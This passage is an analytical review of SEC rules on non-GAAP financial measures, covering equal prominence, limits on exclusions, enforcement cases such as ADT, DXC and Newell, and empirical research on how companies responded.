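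The design works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without a letter, but the SEC doesn't choose recipients at random. Jo and Yang (2020), in *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures*, find that companies were more likely to receive comments on non-GAAP measures if they had poor GAAP results and emphasized the adjusted ones. Companies with poor results may become harder to forecast even without a letter.

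By contrast, a Chinese-language study of comment letters, *美國證管會監管信函對於非公認盈餘可比較性的影響*, found that after companies received letters about any kind of non-GAAP reporting, their non-GAAP earnings became easier to compare with those of other companies, and analysts' forecast errors and disagreement fell. The two results may be compatible because many letters ask for a clearer label or a better explanation, which helps analysts, whereas a letter about an adjusted income statement asks the company to remove information.

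Gomez and colleagues also find that the companies publishing these statements were more complex and had more analysts and institutional investors following them, so the readers who lost the information were disproportionately professionals. Forecast accuracy cannot show whether the change kept less expert readers from mistaking the adjusted column for the accounts. That benefit is so far an assumption, while there is evidence of the harm. This is the weakest part of the staff's position on prominence. Requiring companies to print the GAAP column alongside, in the same type, would seem to meet the staff's concern with less harm. Black and Christensen, in *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting*, similarly argue that the staff's interpretations may have gone too far in restricting some disclosures, and they favor a slight relaxation.

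### MDC Partners and ADT

In November 2012 the SEC staff wrote to MDC Partners, a marketing company, about the prominence of non-GAAP figures in its latest earnings release. The company replied in December that it would comply in future. But in its next six quarterly releases, from February 2013 to April 2014, it again emphasized EBITDA, EBITDA margin and free cash flow over the GAAP equivalents, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of MDC Partners Inc* (2017).

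Prominence was a small part of that case. MDC Partners had also failed to disclose $11.285 million in benefits it paid for its chief executive, including cosmetic surgery and yacht expenses. Its published "organic revenue growth" figure included an undisclosed adjustment and lacked a reconciliation. The SEC charged the missing reconciliation under Regulation G and the prominence failures under the reporting provisions through which Item 10(e) applies. The $1.5 million penalty covered all the violations, so it doesn't show what the prominence failures alone would have cost the company.

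ADT, a home security company, gave adjusted figures more prominence than GAAP ones in two 2018 earnings releases. The headline in March said that adjusted EBITDA was up 8% for the year, and the headline in May said that it was up 7% for the quarter. Neither mentioned net income or loss. The May release then listed nine highlights, including adjusted EBITDA of $620 million and adjusted net income of $249 million, up 26%. The GAAP net loss, which had grown from $141 million to $157 million, appeared only in the paragraphs below. The SEC's *In the Matter of ADT Inc* (2018) found no violation except the lack of equal prominence. ADT settled for $100,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

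Parrino notes that ADT gave percentage changes for its adjusted figures but not for its net loss, so a compliant highlight would have had to both start with the net loss of $157 million and say that it was up 11%.

Pillsbury, a law firm, called ADT the first action over equal prominence, but the National Law Review's *A Generally Accepted Accounting Principles Happy Month in SEC Enforcement* had already said the same of MDC Partners. The description fits MDC Partners better, because the SEC plainly found a prominence violation there. ADT appears to be the first case to rest on prominence alone, and the first over releases that a company issued after the 2016 list. Parrino calls ADT the first prominence action since the list came out, which is true only if cases are dated by their releases. The SEC settled with MDC Partners eight months after the list appeared, but over older releases. Neither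 case was the first under the non-GAAP rules in general, and CFO counted MDC Partners as the third.

### Form and content

A rule about headlines is easy to enforce. Anyone with a copy of ADT's release could see the violation in a minute, without access to the company's books or an opinion on whether its adjustments were reasonable. The staff could therefore enforce the rule mostly by letter. Parrino counts more than 300 staff comments on prominence between May 2016 and June 2019, over half of them in the first year. Prominence still accounted for about a third of the SEC's non-GAAP comment letters from January 2022 to May 2023, according to a study summarized in Mondaq's *Non-GAAP Comment Letters SEC Areas of Focus*.

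Companies can also comply quickly. Parrino cites a review of S&P 500 earnings releases in which the share of companies presenting GAAP figures more prominently rose from 52% to 81% in the first quarter after the 2016 list. Even a warning may have an effect. In Bowen and colleagues' sample, GAAP earnings came first in 19% of releases in 2001 and 51% in 2002, before Item 10(e) existed. The SEC had issued a caution in December 2001, but it coincided with the Enron scandal, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

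The objection is that these rules don't restrict how a company calculates the adjusted figure. Larkfield could add back its rent and electricity bill and still satisfy every item on the prominence list, as long as its release put the GAAP loss first. Equal prominence would have forced Trump Hotels to move its GAAP loss from the tables to the top of its release, but the move would not have revealed the gain from the café.

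Ashby and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. After the staff's 2016 campaign, the amounts that companies excluded became less persistent (they predicted later results less strongly), which suggests that companies were removing fewer ordinary costs. The improvement was short-lived, with persistence later returning to near its 2016 level. The 2016 guidance also dealt with what companies excluded, so this isn't a clean test, but it does suggest that getting a company to rearrange its releases is easier than getting it to change what it counts.

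However, presentation is related to content. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative characteristics of non-GAAP disclosures and non-GAAP earnings quality*, scored disclosures on 12 features of presentation and found that companies with more transparent disclosures tended to exclude more transitory items and were less likely to exclude costs aggressively. This is probably partly because companies choose how open to be. If a rule makes them all adopt the same layout, readers can infer less from it about which companies are being candid.

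The prominence rule is therefore worth having, but only to make sure that people who read just the top of a release see the GAAP result. The SEC staff don't expect it to fix a bad measure. In guidance added in December 2022, they say that some non-GAAP measures could mislead investors so badly that even extensive, detailed disclosure about each adjustment would not help.

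## Limits on what a company may leave out

Two sets of rules restrict the adjustments a company may make. Item 10(e) prohibits a few specific adjustments in documents filed with the SEC. Regulation G bans misleading presentation of any adjusted figure a public company publishes, and the SEC staff have explained in numbered questions and answers which adjustments they think could violate that ban.

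### The two-year test

A company may not remove a charge or gain from a performance measure as "non-recurring, infrequent or unusual" if a similar one occurred in the past two years, or if another is reasonably likely in the next two. The SEC first proposed banning the adjustment whenever the item was reasonably likely to recur, and added the two-year limits in the final version.

In Question 102.03, the SEC staff say that the limit on excluding a cost as non-recurring depends on how the company describes the cost. A company that can't call a cost non-recurring may still exclude it, subject to the other rules.

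Larkfield had restructuring charges of $6.0 million last quarter and $1.0 million a year earlier, so the latest charge fails the test. The company can fix its quarterly report by deleting one word:

| | Draft | As filed |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the reconciliation | Non-recurring restructuring charges | Restructuring charges |
| Amount added back | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Adjusted net income | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |

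The staff's reading follows the text of Item 10(e), which covers only items "identified as" non-recurring. It prevents a false label, which helps someone who studies the reconciliation but not someone who looks only at the $4.0 million. The test also doesn't apply to the earnings release, which Larkfield furnishes rather than files, so only Regulation G's general ban would stop Larkfield from using "non-recurring" there.

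### Cash charges and the EBITDA exemption

Liquidity measures are meant to show how much cash a business generates. Item 10(e) prohibits a company from excluding any charge from these measures if it has paid or will have to pay the charge in cash, or would have had to pay in cash if it couldn't settle some other way, such as in shares. If Larkfield's operations generated $3.0 million of cash last quarter after $5.0 million of severance pay, it could not report "adjusted operating cash flow" of $8.0 million in a filed document by adding back the severance.

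EBITDA leaves out interest and taxes, which companies pay in cash, so the ban would have covered it too. Commenters including Intel and Ernst & Young raised the problem. The SEC exempted EBITDA and EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) because they were already in wide use, without arguing that either was a good measure of liquidity. Yet in the same release, it told companies that they could not justify a measure solely by pointing out that analysts used it.

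The exemption doesn't cover "adjusted EBITDA" that also leaves out severance pay, but the staff make an exception for loan agreements. If Larkfield's bank can demand repayment when adjusted EBITDA falls below a set level, investors may need to know how close the company is to that level. Larkfield may then have to disclose the figure as the loan agreement defines it.

The ban covers only liquidity measures, so a company can still leave the same severance pay out of adjusted EBITDA if it presents the figure as a performance measure. The staff have closed a similar gap for per-share figures. A company may not publish a liquidity measure per share, and the staff classify a measure by its substance, whatever the company calls it.

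### Normal operating costs

Neither prohibition would stop Larkfield from adding its rent back to its adjusted profit. But the staff say in Question 100.01 that a performance measure could be misleading if it excludes the normal, recurring, cash operating expenses of running the business. To decide what is normal, they look at the company's operations, strategy, industry and regulation. Since December 2022 they have counted an operating expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals.

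That definition doesn't match the two-year test. If Larkfield overhauls its factory every four years, it may call the cost non-recurring under Item 10(e), because the last overhaul and the next are both more than two years away. Under Question 100.01 the same cost is recurring, and the staff could object to Larkfield leaving it out if they also considered it a normal expense for the business.

Cravath's *SEC Continues To Focus on Non-GAAP Measures* (2023), a law firm's guide to the 2022 changes, gives examples of exclusions that the staff may question:

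- the cost of opening new stores, restaurants or gyms, if the company opens them in the normal course of business
- rent, in industries such as airlines and gaming
- a drug company's upfront and milestone payments under research agreements
- acquisition costs, if the company makes acquisitions frequently.

The answer to Question 100.01 mentions only cash expenses. It therefore doesn't address the non-cash amortization and stock pay that make up $18.0 million of the $24.0 million of costs Larkfield adds back.

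WeWork, the shared office company, published the best-known example of a figure that left out ordinary costs. When it sold bonds in 2018, it showed investors its "community adjusted EBITDA", which excluded marketing, administration, and development and design costs as well as the items EBITDA usually excludes. By this measure WeWork made a profit of $233 million in 2017, a year in which it lost about $900 million. The figure still deducted the cost of running the buildings, so it gave some idea of what they earned before central costs, but WeWork could not have operated without paying those. The company was private at the time, so Regulation G didn't apply and the SEC imposed no penalty over the figure.

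Tariffs are a harder case, because a company that suddenly has to pay them may reasonably want to show how it would have done without them. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, argued in 2025 that excluding tariffs was much like excluding a rise in commodity prices, since both are recurring cash expenses. It predicted that such adjustments would be disapproved of, and Intelligize's *SEC Weighs in on Tariff Accounting, Just in Time* (2026) concludes from later remarks by SEC staff that it was right. Intelligize suggests that managers estimate what tariffs cost them, which would let investors make the adjustment themselves without being given a second profit figure.

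### One-sided, inconsistent and mislabeled figures

Three more of the staff's answers concern how a company applies its adjustments, whatever the costs are.

Under Question 100.03, a measure could be misleading if it removes non-recurring charges but keeps non-recurring gains from the same period. Trump Hotels did this in 1999. If Larkfield had included the $4.0 million gain on its warehouse, its adjusted profit after tax would have been $7.2 million instead of $4.0 million.

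Question 100.02 covers changes in how a company calculates a measure from one period to the next. Suppose Larkfield spent $2.0 million on a patent lawsuit in the latest quarter and the same amount a year earlier, but adds back only the latest amount. With tax at 20%, its adjusted profit becomes $5.6 million, up 75% from $3.2 million. If it adds back the cost in both periods, the earlier figure becomes $4.8 million and the increase is 17%. The staff expect a company to disclose and explain such a change and, if it is significant enough, to recalculate the earlier figures.

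The staff are firmest about labels. In most of these answers they write that an adjustment "could" or "may" mislead, but in Question 100.05 they list labels that "would violate" Regulation G. A company may not use the name of a GAAP line for a figure it calculates differently, so Larkfield can't call its adjusted gross profit of $42.0 million "gross profit" when the GAAP figure is $34.0 million. It also may not subtract some expenses from revenue and call the result "net revenue", and it must identify non-GAAP measures as such. Item 10(e) already banned confusing titles in filed documents, and Question 100.05 applies the same idea to press releases and speeches.

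### Individually tailored accounting

The staff also object when a company replaces an accounting rule with one of its own, which they call individually tailored accounting. Suppose that on 1 September Larkfield bills customers $12.0 million for a year of equipment maintenance. Under GAAP it earns $1.0 million of this each month. If it counted the revenue when it sent the bills, the quarters would look very different:

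| $ million | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Aug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue when earned (GAAP) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Revenue when billed | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |

Counting revenue when it is billed would add $11.0 million to the first quarter, far more than Larkfield's adjusted profit, even though the company still has to provide eleven months of maintenance. It would subtract the same amount from later quarters.

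Before 2016, companies thought they could publish such a figure if they explained it properly. Many used it to show how much new business they had won, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Releases New Guidance on Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2016). In a May 2016 speech, Wesley Bricker, then the SEC's deputy chief accountant, objected that a subscription company using this method calculates revenue as though it sold products. Less than two weeks later, SEC staff ruled out the practice in Question 100.04.

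The staff widened that answer in 2022 to include switching from accrual accounting, which records costs and revenue as they arise, to counting cash as it comes in or goes out. Another example concerns resellers. A reseller that charges a customer $100 and pays its supplier $85 has revenue of $100 if GAAP treats it as the seller, and $15 if GAAP treats it as an agent. It may not choose whichever figure looks better. Cravath warns that once the staff have called a measure individually tailored, a company will find it hard to change their minds.

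The staff accept that every non-GAAP measure departs from GAAP, but they distinguish between removing an amount that GAAP has determined and changing the method that determines it. This distinction is clear enough for the maintenance contracts but less clear for stock pay. A company that adds back all its stock pay every quarter in effect applies an accounting rule that stock pay is not an expense, but the staff don't treat this as tailored accounting.

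### DXC and Newell

DXC Technology, an IT services company formed by a merger in April 2017, excluded what it called transaction, separation and integration costs from its adjusted earnings. These included more than $38 million, over six quarters, for closing a data center and moving its work to another. According to Cooley PubCo's (2023) summary of the SEC's order, the landlord had told one of the companies before the merger that it would have to leave, so the move would have been necessary even without the merger. An assistant controller who questioned the cost learned only the technically correct explanation that it came from combining two sites after the merger.

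| Quarter | Adjusted net income as reported | Overstated by at least |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, fiscal 2019 | $573 million | $29 million |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2019 | $589 million | $30 million |
| First quarter, fiscal 2020 | $472 million | $24 million |

Each overstatement was about 5% of the reported figure and included other misclassified costs. DXC's accountants had drafted a policy on adjusted figures, but the company never adopted one. The accountants received spreadsheets of tens of thousands of poorly described items. Some of them assumed the finance team had already checked the items, while some of the finance team assumed checking was the accountants' job. The assistant controller complained in writing in consecutive quarters that he had not received the documents he had requested. In March 2023 the SEC (2023) found that DXC had been negligent, and the company agreed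 to pay $8 million without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's main complaint was that DXC excluded costs that didn't fit its own description of the adjustment. No outside reader could have discovered this from the reconciliation, because it would have shown a plausible label and added up correctly. The case also supports judging adjustments by how companies describe them, as the staff do in Question 102.03. An accurate description would at least have shown investors that DXC was leaving out the cost of an ordinary move.

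Newell Brands, a consumer products company, misused an adjusted sales figure it called "core sales". It put the figure's growth in the headlines of its earnings releases, and analysts followed it, according to an extract from the SEC's findings published by NYU Law. Cooley PubCo (2023) describes how the company increased the reported growth in 2016 and 2017 by moving orders into earlier quarters, reclassifying items and reducing its accruals, the amounts set aside for costs not yet paid. Its chief executive, Michael Polk, ordered staff to "scrub" the accruals after learning that the company expected a "massive" shortfall for the quarter.

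Newell told investors that sales growth was "strong" or "solid" in quarters it internally called disappointing. The SEC (2023) found violations of the antifraud law and of Regulation G's ban on misleading measures, and some of the accounting also broke GAAP. Newell paid $12.5 million and Polk $110,000, without admitting or denying the findings. A rule about which items a company may exclude would not have covered the orders that Newell moved, because the sales figures it used to calculate core sales were already distorted.

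### Staff guidance from 2003 to 2025

The staff first published answers about the non-GAAP rules in 2003. These allowed companies to exclude recurring costs if they could show that the resulting measure was useful. In January 2010 the staff replaced them with a more permissive set. Under Question 102.03 of the new set, companies could make the adjustments "they believe are appropriate", subject to the rules.

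By 2016 senior SEC officials were complaining publicly about how freely companies used adjusted figures, and in May the staff added Questions 100.01 to 100.04. In Question 102.03 they still allowed companies to exclude a recurring cost, adding only a reference to Question 100.01, where they warned that doing so might be misleading.

The December 2022 revision broadened the definition of "recurring" and added the further examples of tailored accounting and the answer on labels. Cravath thinks most of the revision formalizes what the staff had already been telling companies in letters and speeches. But it believes Question 100.06, on measures that remain misleading however much a company discloses about them, is a new position.

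This guidance isn't binding, but a company that loses an argument with the staff generally has to drop the adjustment from its next publication, including from any earlier periods shown for comparison. At a conference in December 2025, Sarah Lowe, a deputy chief accountant in the division that reviews filings, said a company might reasonably need longer if the objection arrived days before its earnings release. She also rejected two common defenses, saying that a misleading measure is not generally acceptable just because managers use it themselves or investors expect to see it. She announced no new interpretations for that year (Ho, 2025, *SEC Officials*).

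### Whether the staff have gone too far

Black and Christensen called for slightly looser enforcement in 2018 in response to the 2016 guidance, and the staff have since become stricter. Companies can reasonably complain that in 2016 the staff ended a widely accepted way of reporting revenue by publishing an answer on a website, without the public comment and commissioners' vote that a new rule would have needed. The 2022 definition of "recurring" is also very broad, since most large costs happen to a company more than once. A company has to guess whether the staff will consider a cost normal, and it may drop a useful adjustment to avoid a dispute.

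The evidence on persistence shows that companies mostly exclude amounts that matter less for later results, but also some costs that continue. Question 102.03 lets them exclude the continuing costs if they describe them carefully. Without Question 100.01, little beyond the general ban on misleading figures would stop a company from excluding its rent.

As alternatives to restriction, Black and Christensen support plans by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes GAAP, to have companies break down their income statements in more detail. The added detail would let readers make their own adjustments. They also suggest that regulators consider giving auditors a more direct role in checking non-GAAP figures. An auditor might well have asked DXC for the documents that its assistant controller never got. But neither change would stop a company from openly excluding ordinary costs and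 putting the resulting profit in a headline.

The staff's position is strongest on one-sided adjustments, unexplained changes of method and false labels. These limits put almost no burden on honest companies, and they don't require the staff to decide which costs matter to investors. The critics have a better case against Question 100.01, which does require that judgment. The staff could answer much of their criticism by publishing more examples of irregular costs it would let companies exclude.

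### The 2026 review of Regulation S-K

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, is reviewing all of Regulation S-K, including Item 10(e). On 13 January 2026, he asked the public how to focus the regulation on material information and remove the rest (Atkins, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The SEC later invited people to mark up the regulation's text and send data on compliance costs, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). In May, Atkins said the staff were "well underway" in exploring amendments (King & Spalding, 2026).

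The SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 10(e). Haughey (2026), in *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*, mentions no such change among the proposals published by 1 September, and expects general disclosure reform to take until about mid-2027. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would amend several other items of Regulation S-K but not Item 10.

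In May the SEC proposed letting companies file reports every six months instead of every quarter, which could indirectly affect Item 10(e). The non-GAAP rules would still apply to the new reports, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, but auditors would no longer review the figures for the first and third quarters. The SEC therefore asked whether companies that choose six-monthly reports should have to file their earnings releases instead of furnishing them (DLA Piper, 2026). Filing would subject those releases to the two-year test and the ban on excluding cash charges, a step the SEC decided against in 2003.

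If the SEC repealed Item 10(e), both of those prohibitions and the equal prominence requirement would end. Regulation G is a separate regulation and would remain, as would Questions 100.01 to 100.05, which interpret it. Larkfield would no longer have to apply the two-year test before calling its restructuring charge non-recurring, but the SEC staff could still object if the company excluded its rent.

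## What companies did after the rules came in

After the SEC's warning in December 2001 and Regulation G in 2003, companies published fewer adjusted figures and left fewer ordinary costs out of them, but neither change lasted. Some companies also seem to have responded by displacement, which means switching to a permitted way of giving the same impression after a regulator restricts another.

### Exclusion persistence

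Researchers can't observe why a manager excluded a cost, so most of them look at the company's later results. Exclusion persistence is how strongly the amounts a company excludes predict those results. High persistence suggests that the company excluded recurring costs.

Suppose Larkfield excludes $1 million of fire damage and $1 million of rent from this quarter's adjusted profit. The fire doesn't happen again, so it doesn't reduce profit over the next four quarters. The rent reduces profit by $1 million in each of those quarters, or $4 million in total. For each dollar excluded, the scale therefore runs from zero for a true one-off to $4 for a cost that continues unchanged.

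Kolev and colleagues estimated where the average exclusion falls on that scale, using this equation:

> Operating income over the next four quarters = a + b × adjusted earnings + c × exclusions + d × (exclusions × after) + controls

"After" is 1 from the third quarter of 2001 and 0 before, so c describes the earlier period and c + d the later one. The controls include sales growth, size, age, earnings volatility and whether the company made a loss. The outcome is operating income because it includes recurring costs but omits one-time items. Future adjusted earnings would have been a poor choice because a company that excludes its rent every quarter always leaves it out of that figure, so the rent would appear not to recur.

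Their estimate of c was −0.55. If two similar companies have the same adjusted earnings but one excluded $1 more in costs, the equation predicts that the company with more exclusions will earn 55 cents less over the next year. That is about a seventh of the $4 by which a fully recurring cost would reduce earnings. This average is consistent with one excluded dollar in seven being something like rent and the rest being one-offs, or with most of the costs tapering off gradually. A dollar of adjusted earnings predicted $2.44 of operating income over the same four quarters.

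### From 55 cents to 24

Kolev and colleagues studied 104,954 company-quarters from 7,904 companies, from the second quarter of 1998 to the third quarter of 2004. They split the sample in mid-2001, when the SEC's concern was already public. They estimated d at 0.31, so $1 of exclusions predicted only 24 cents of later expenses after the split.

The result is weaker among the 2,126 companies with data for at least 22 of the 26 quarters. Their figure fell from 29 cents to 22, a drop that is not statistically significant. Part of the drop in the full sample may therefore come from companies entering and leaving the data rather than from companies changing what they excluded.

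Kolev and colleagues found 28 companies that gave up adjusted earnings. These companies had excluded something from earnings in more than half of their quarters before mid-2001 and never did so afterwards. Before they stopped, $1 of their exclusions predicted $1.71 of later expenses. The researchers also read one earlier press release from each of these companies and one from a comparable company. Among releases that gave an adjusted figure, they could reconcile it to GAAP in 55% of those from companies that later stopped and 71% of those from the comparison companies. The companies that later stopped had excluded amortization more often (20% against 4.8%), but restructuring charges about equally often. The SEC seems to have discouraged the worst figures here, though 28 companies is a small group.

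Regulation G applied to every listed company at once, so there was no comparable group of US companies outside it. Kolev and colleagues could only compare one period with another, so anything else that changed around 2001 could also explain the differences they found.

The most obvious alternative explanation was a change in accounting for goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Until 2001, companies wrote goodwill off gradually, and many added the charge back to their non-GAAP earnings every quarter. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2001, a new standard ended the gradual write-off and required companies to record a loss only when goodwill had lost value. An occasional exclusion therefore replaced a recurring one, which would lower the persistence of exclusions even if no manager had become more careful. Kolev and colleagues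 repeated the analysis without the quarters in which companies wrote down goodwill, and then without any quarters in which companies had goodwill on the balance sheet. The results were similar both times.

They also ran the same test on the 26 quarters before their sample, from late 1991 to early 1998, and found no improvement, so the fall doesn't look like part of a long-running trend. But the test can't rule out other events of 2001 and 2002 as causes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made executives certify their accounts and imposed new requirements on audit committees and internal controls, any of which might have made managers more cautious.

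Another limitation is that Kolev and colleagues took adjusted earnings from I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' figures, instead of from companies' own releases. Analysts usually start from the company's number but put some recurring costs back in. Once companies had to publish reconciliations, analysts could do this more accurately, so persistence would have fallen even if companies had excluded the same costs as before.

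### Ordinary costs under a special label

Kolev and colleagues then split exclusions into special items, which are gains or charges classed as unusual or infrequent, and everything else, such as amortization or research spending. The two moved in opposite directions:

| Later expenses predicted by $1 of exclusions | Before mid-2001 | After |
|---|---|---|
| All exclusions | $0.55 | $0.24 |
| Exclusions other than special items | $1.73 | $1.07 |
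| Special items | −$0.56 | −$0.27 |
| Special items, with a different set of controls | −$0.03 | $0.20 |

A negative amount means that companies with larger special charges went on to earn more, as a company might after closing a loss-making factory. That benefit halved with one set of controls. With the other set, which an earlier study had used, special charges went from predicting almost no later expenses to predicting 20 cents of them. The change was statistically significant with both sets, even among the companies with nearly complete data, for which the overall improvement was not significant.

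The likely explanation is that some managers moved ordinary costs into special items. Larkfield could include routine severance pay in its restructuring charge. Its reconciliation would still add up, and readers would see a plausible label. Net income would stay the same, and according to research that Kolev and colleagues cite, auditors are less likely to insist on a correction that doesn't change net income. DXC later excluded the cost of an ordinary data center move under a similarly plausible label.

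Companies also had more genuine special charges in a recession, so the decline might reflect the economy. But after 2001, special items were most persistent at the companies that had cut back their other exclusions. Displacement would produce that pattern, but a recession alone might not. Kolev and colleagues describe this result but don't publish the estimates, so its strength is hard to judge.

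Other companies may have used a simpler method, which was to publish no adjusted figure. *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* (Black, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) cites two 2014 studies in which some companies did this opportunistically when their GAAP earnings included a one-time gain that an adjusted figure would have removed. Regulation G sets conditions for adjusted figures but never requires a company to publish one. If the café gain had been Trump Hotels' only unusual item, the company could have announced its GAAP earnings with no adjusted figure to reconcile, subject only to the general ban on misleading investors.

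### Frequency, size and beaten forecasts

Kolev and colleagues summarize a 2006 study in which Marques read the press releases of 361 large companies from 2001 to 2003. She found that the companies published adjusted figures significantly less often after the SEC stepped in. According to Jo and Yang, she found that adjusted earnings became less common after Regulation G, while other non-GAAP measures had already declined after the 2001 warning.

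Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, found that companies excluded both special and other items modestly less often, and that the exclusions were smaller. Adjusted earnings also became modestly less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. But share prices became less closely related to the gap between forecast and reported earnings. Heflin and Hsu concluded that the rules had also made companies less willing to use adjusted figures for their proper purpose of showing the part of earnings likely to last.

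Like Kolev and colleagues, Heflin and Hsu relied on analysts' data, but Black and colleagues collected the companies' own figures. Their search returned 106,638 press releases from 1998 to 2006. Of these, 24,018 gave an adjusted quarterly figure, and 8,136 of those had complete enough data to use. The researchers compared each figure with the one analysts used for the same quarter, reasoning that a manager's exclusion of a cost is more likely to be aggressive if analysts don't exclude it too.

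Aggressive reporting became somewhat less common after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Managers excluded more recurring costs than analysts did in 17.1% of these company-quarters, down from 21.3% before the Act. The share in which a company beat the forecast on its own figure but missed it on the analysts' figure fell from 4.9% to 4.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The kinds of cost that companies excluded changed more. Companies excluded depreciation and amortization from 62% of adjusted figures in 2001 and from far fewer after 2002, while becoming more likely to exclude interest, tax and stock pay. New accounting rules explain some of this. The goodwill standard removed one common charge, and from mid-2005 another standard required companies to count stock pay as an expense, giving them a new cost to exclude. But the stock pay standard doesn't explain all of the change. When Black and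 colleagues left out the quarters after it took effect, managers were still more likely than before to exclude stock pay when analysts didn't, although the effect was weaker.

### The 2010 guidance

Managers and analysts each provided adjusted earnings for between 20% and 30% of companies in 2003, and for between 50% and 60% in 2015. In January 2010, the SEC staff issued guidance that many people read as a relaxation of the rules, according to Ashby and colleagues. The guidance can't have started the increase, which had begun well before 2010.

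The persistence of excluded costs fits the timing of the guidance better. In Ashby and colleagues' yearly estimates, it generally fell from 2003 to 2011, then rose to a peak in 2015 and 2016, so companies began to exclude more recurring costs soon after the guidance came out. This timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the guidance caused the change, because the guidance, like Regulation G, applied to every company, and new accounting standards had also encouraged managers to exclude recurring non-cash costs.

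### How comment letters work

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review each public company's filings at least once every three years. If the staff have concerns, they send the company numbered comments, often asking it to justify a figure or change it in future filings. The company replies, and the exchange continues until the staff write that they have no further comments. The SEC publishes the letters at least 20 days after the review ends. It files each letter under its original date, so investors have to piece the exchange together.

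A letter, unlike a rule, goes to one company about its own figures, so the staff can object to a misleading measure without discouraging useful ones at other companies. Researchers can also compare companies that received comments on their adjusted figures with companies that were reviewed at about the same time and received none.

Jo and Yang counted 47,133 opening letters from 2004 to July 2016, of which 4,496 raised non-GAAP measures. They read 573 that dealt with adjusted earnings in earnings releases, and sorted the complaints:

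| Complaint | Letters |
|---|---|
| Full non-GAAP income statement | 312 |
| Doubtful exclusions | 188 |
| Other problems of prominence | 125 |
| No clear explanation of why the measure is useful | 81 |
| Missing or unsuitable reconciliation | 74 |

(One letter could contain several complaints.)

More than half of the letters objected to a table format. Companies were no more likely to receive a letter if they excluded larger amounts or turned a GAAP loss into an adjusted profit. The exclusions averaged 0.9% of share price at companies that received a letter and 1.6% at the comparison companies. The staff may have been looking at the kind of cost a company excluded rather than the amount, but they also wrote most often about the faults that were easiest to see.

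### What the letters changed

Jo and Yang matched 604 earnings releases that drew a non-GAAP comment with 674 from companies of similar size, mostly in the same industry, whose reviews raised other matters. They compared the two groups' next releases. Companies that had received a non-GAAP comment were 1.8 percentage points more likely to stop publishing adjusted figures; about 8% of the whole sample stopped. Those that kept publishing them moved adjusted earnings away from the headline, dropped their non-GAAP income statements and wrote more about their measures.

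The companies did not significantly change the amount they excluded, even when their letters had specifically questioned the exclusions. Those exchanges were also particularly hard to conclude. A company can easily move a number down the page, but changing how it calculates the number could mean reporting a lower profit. Managers appear to have defended their calculations and usually kept them.

This is better causal evidence than the studies of Regulation G offer. But Jo and Yang did not check whether the two groups had followed similar paths before the letters arrived, because that would have required collecting much more data by hand. Recipients might already have been toning down their releases. This doubt applies mainly to the changes in presentation, since they found no change in the amounts.

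A total can also stay the same while its components change. Larkfield could stop adding back $2 million of rent and start adding back $2 million of acquisition costs, and Jo and Yang's measure would show no difference. They acknowledge that they didn't test for this.

### 2016 and after

In May 2016 the staff tightened their guidance and followed it with a campaign of letters. The share of companies whose managers published adjusted earnings dropped that year and has since leveled off at around 43%. Analysts' use of adjusted figures recovered to a peak of 57% in 2018, then slipped to about 50%. The gap between larger and smaller companies has grown. In 2023, 58% of larger companies published adjusted earnings per share, compared with 20% of smaller ones.

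The fall in persistence after the campaign was temporary, as one would expect if companies were responding to the staff's attention and relaxed when it moved elsewhere. Ashby and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, because they have no comparison group of companies outside the campaign.

Over the longer period, the change is large:

| | 2003–2012 | 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company-quarters with adjusted earnings from managers or analysts | 37.4% | 55.2% |
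| Share of these in which only managers gave an adjusted figure | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Later operating earnings lost per $1 of excluded costs | $0.24 | $0.64 |
| Later operating cash flow lost per $1 of excluded costs | $0.10 | $0.27 |

(Ashby and colleagues report persistence as a positive number and Kolev and colleagues as a negative one, because they subtract in opposite directions when calculating exclusions. The meaning is the same.)

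Persistence more than doubled on both measures. The median recurring costs that managers excluded also rose, from 6 cents a share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023, and total exclusions doubled from 11 cents to 22. By the end of the period, 89% of managers' adjusted figures left out some recurring cost, up from 68% in 2003. In a smaller sample that Ashby and colleagues read by hand, the largest exclusions in the earlier decade were mostly irregular items, such as goodwill losses, unusual tax items and lawsuit settlements. Goodwill losses were still the largest in the later decade, but stock pay and amortization had risen to rank next.

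Companies are excluding some costs that they will have to pay in cash again. If they left out only non-cash costs and one-offs, exclusions should not predict later cash flow, but the cash flow row shows that $1 of exclusions now predicts 27 cents less. Companies might reply that stock pay and amortization are supposed to recur, and that they exclude these costs because they use no cash. This defense is partly right, since 27 cents is much less than 64.

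Analysts used to provide a check on this. Between 2003 and 2012, when analysts published an adjusted figure, alone or alongside managers, the excluded costs had little or no significant relation to later cash flow. In the recent decade, the excluded costs have been persistent whoever published the figure. Managers' figures that analysts don't match are still the worst, and $1 of exclusions in them predicts operating earnings about $1.10 lower. But such figures have become much rarer. Managers may have become more restrained, or analysts may have become more willing to accept what managers leave out. The second explanation seems more likely, because the exclusions they agree on have become more persistent.

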